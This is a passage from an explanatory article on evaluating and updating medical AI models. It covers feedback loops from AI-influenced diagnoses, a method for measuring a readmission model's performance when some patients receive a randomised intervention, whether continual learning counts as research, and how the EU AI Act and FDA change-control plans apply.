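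Feng and colleagues conclude that using the third criterion with ordinary records would be a reasonable choice for this algorithm, and it would spare the hospital a randomised study. But it assumes that the records contain everything that affected both the doctor's decision and the patient's outcome, which the hospital can't verify. It also assumes that the recorded outcome is correct, which is reasonable for readmission. If a hospital compared an AI's polyp grades with pathologists' AI-influenced grades, though, the running total could stay flat while the threshold drifted. The researchers leave to future work how to monitor an algorithm under selective verification or when readers rely too much on AI.

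If a hospital randomises an intervention, it can use data from both groups to evaluate a model. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens consider trials in which some patients get help, such as a phone call after discharge, and others don't (*Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, AAAI 2026). To find out how well a model predicts readmission without the call, researchers normally use only the control group. Adding the patients who were called without correcting for the call's effect can mislead them. If the calls prevent readmission mainly in patients whom the better of two models ranked as highest risk, that model will look worse than it is.

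Their method estimates what would have happened to the treated patients without the call. In the first calculation, a patient with an estimated 30% chance of readmission counts as 0.3 of a readmitted patient and 0.7 of one who was not readmitted. The second calculation starts from the treated patients' real outcomes and corrects them for the estimated effect of the call. The method averages the AUCs from the two calculations and combines the result with the control group's AUC. On artificial and real data, this combined AUC was a more reliable guide to the better of competing models than the control group's AUC alone.

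The accuracy of the result depends on how accurate the estimates of risk and treatment effect are. The paper focuses on AUC, which can miss a shifted threshold, but Chen and colleagues say the method extends to other measures of yes-or-no predictions. A hospital could therefore also use it to track sensitivity and the false-positive rate.

### Whether updating a model is research

Withholding a useful tool from some patients to improve it for others looks like medical research, which normally requires review by an ethics committee and often the patients' consent. In *Should the Use of Adaptive Machine Learning Systems in Medicine be Classified as Research?*, Sparrow, Hatherley and colleagues (2024) argue that using a system that keeps learning should count as research even without a holdout set.

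Their main argument is that training the first version of a medical model is research, and later training serves the same purpose with newer data. A patient would usually get the same benefit from a version that didn't learn from their case, so the learning is for future patients. Learning from cases also gives the manufacturer a reason to want certain patients, especially those with rare diseases, to use the product whether or not it is the best choice for them. The researchers make an exception for a device that learns from only one patient to treat that patient better, such as an implant that predicts a person's seizures.

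One objection is that this kind of learning is quality improvement, which hospitals can often do without a full research review. Sparrow and colleagues reply that quality improvement aims to improve care in a particular place, whereas most of these systems produce knowledge for use elsewhere. They accept that the objection is more plausible when a hospital trains a system on data from its own patients to improve their care.

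The readmission trial that Chen and colleagues used is close to that case. Michigan Medicine already phoned patients after discharge, and the trial withheld the calls from a randomly chosen control group. One aim was to decide whether the hospital should switch to a newer prediction model. The university's review board classified the trial as quality improvement and waived consent.

A holdout set for a commercial product fits that category less well, since the company will sell the improved model to other hospitals. Sparrow and colleagues' reasoning implies a stronger case for review here than for ordinary retraining, because the held-out patients give up a possible benefit as well as contributing data. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that holding no one out also harms patients, because everyone then gets worse predictions. They accept that this argument fails where leaving even one patient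 without a prediction would be unacceptable. A holdout set is easier to justify for a condition such as tooth decay, where ordinary care is often good enough and a missed case is seldom dangerous.

Asking for consent could make the holdout set less representative, because the people who agree may differ from those who refuse. Sparrow and colleagues accept that a committee might waive consent when the risk is low. They also suggest letting only some devices keep learning, treating that as research, and then giving the results to everyone else. A few hospitals could keep holdout sets on behalf of all the others, though their patients would bear the whole burden.

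### What the EU and FDA rules cover

*Article 15* of the European Union's AI Act explicitly covers feedback loops. Developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release must prevent outputs that may be biased from influencing the systems' later inputs, or minimize that risk. They must also take measures against any loops that remain.

Most AI-enabled medical devices count as high-risk because an outside body has to assess them before sale, but the duty doesn't apply to them yet. An amendment to the Act, in force since 27 July 2026 (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*), moved the start date for high-risk AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). For medical devices, that is a year later than planned (Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*).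 The law could change again before then, since the Commission has proposed limiting how far the AI Act applies to medical devices.

In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve future updates in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The agency's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*, the plan lists the updates the manufacturer intends to make and the steps it will follow for data, training, testing and release. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new application, as long as it follows those steps.

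Those steps include choosing the reference standard, on which protection against feedback loops depends. If a plan lets the manufacturer test updates against diagnoses from hospitals that use the device, each update could pass even as the threshold drifts. Requiring tests against unaided readings of a hidden set of cases would reveal the drift. FDA reviewers can tell which kind of plan they have by asking whether the people who supplied the reference diagnoses had seen the device's output. According to Bilionis and colleagues, few authorised AI devices have any reported retraining after release, so the question may rarely have come up so far.

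Neither rule directly addresses a new product trained on an archive that another company's AI has influenced. Article 15's passage on feedback loops covers systems that continue to learn after release, but the new product learned from the archive before release and may not change afterward. An FDA change control plan covers updates to one manufacturer's device, so the first company's plan doesn't cover a competitor's product trained on the hospital's records.

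Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to consider where their training data came from and to examine them for biases that could endanger people, especially where outputs influence later inputs. That examination could reasonably include labels shaped by another company's AI, but Article 10 doesn't require an independent reference standard. In the United States, a product trained on such labels would go through the FDA's ordinary review, where officials could ask how the labels were made. In either case, the developer can give a useful answer only if the hospital recorded which diagnoses its doctors made with AI.
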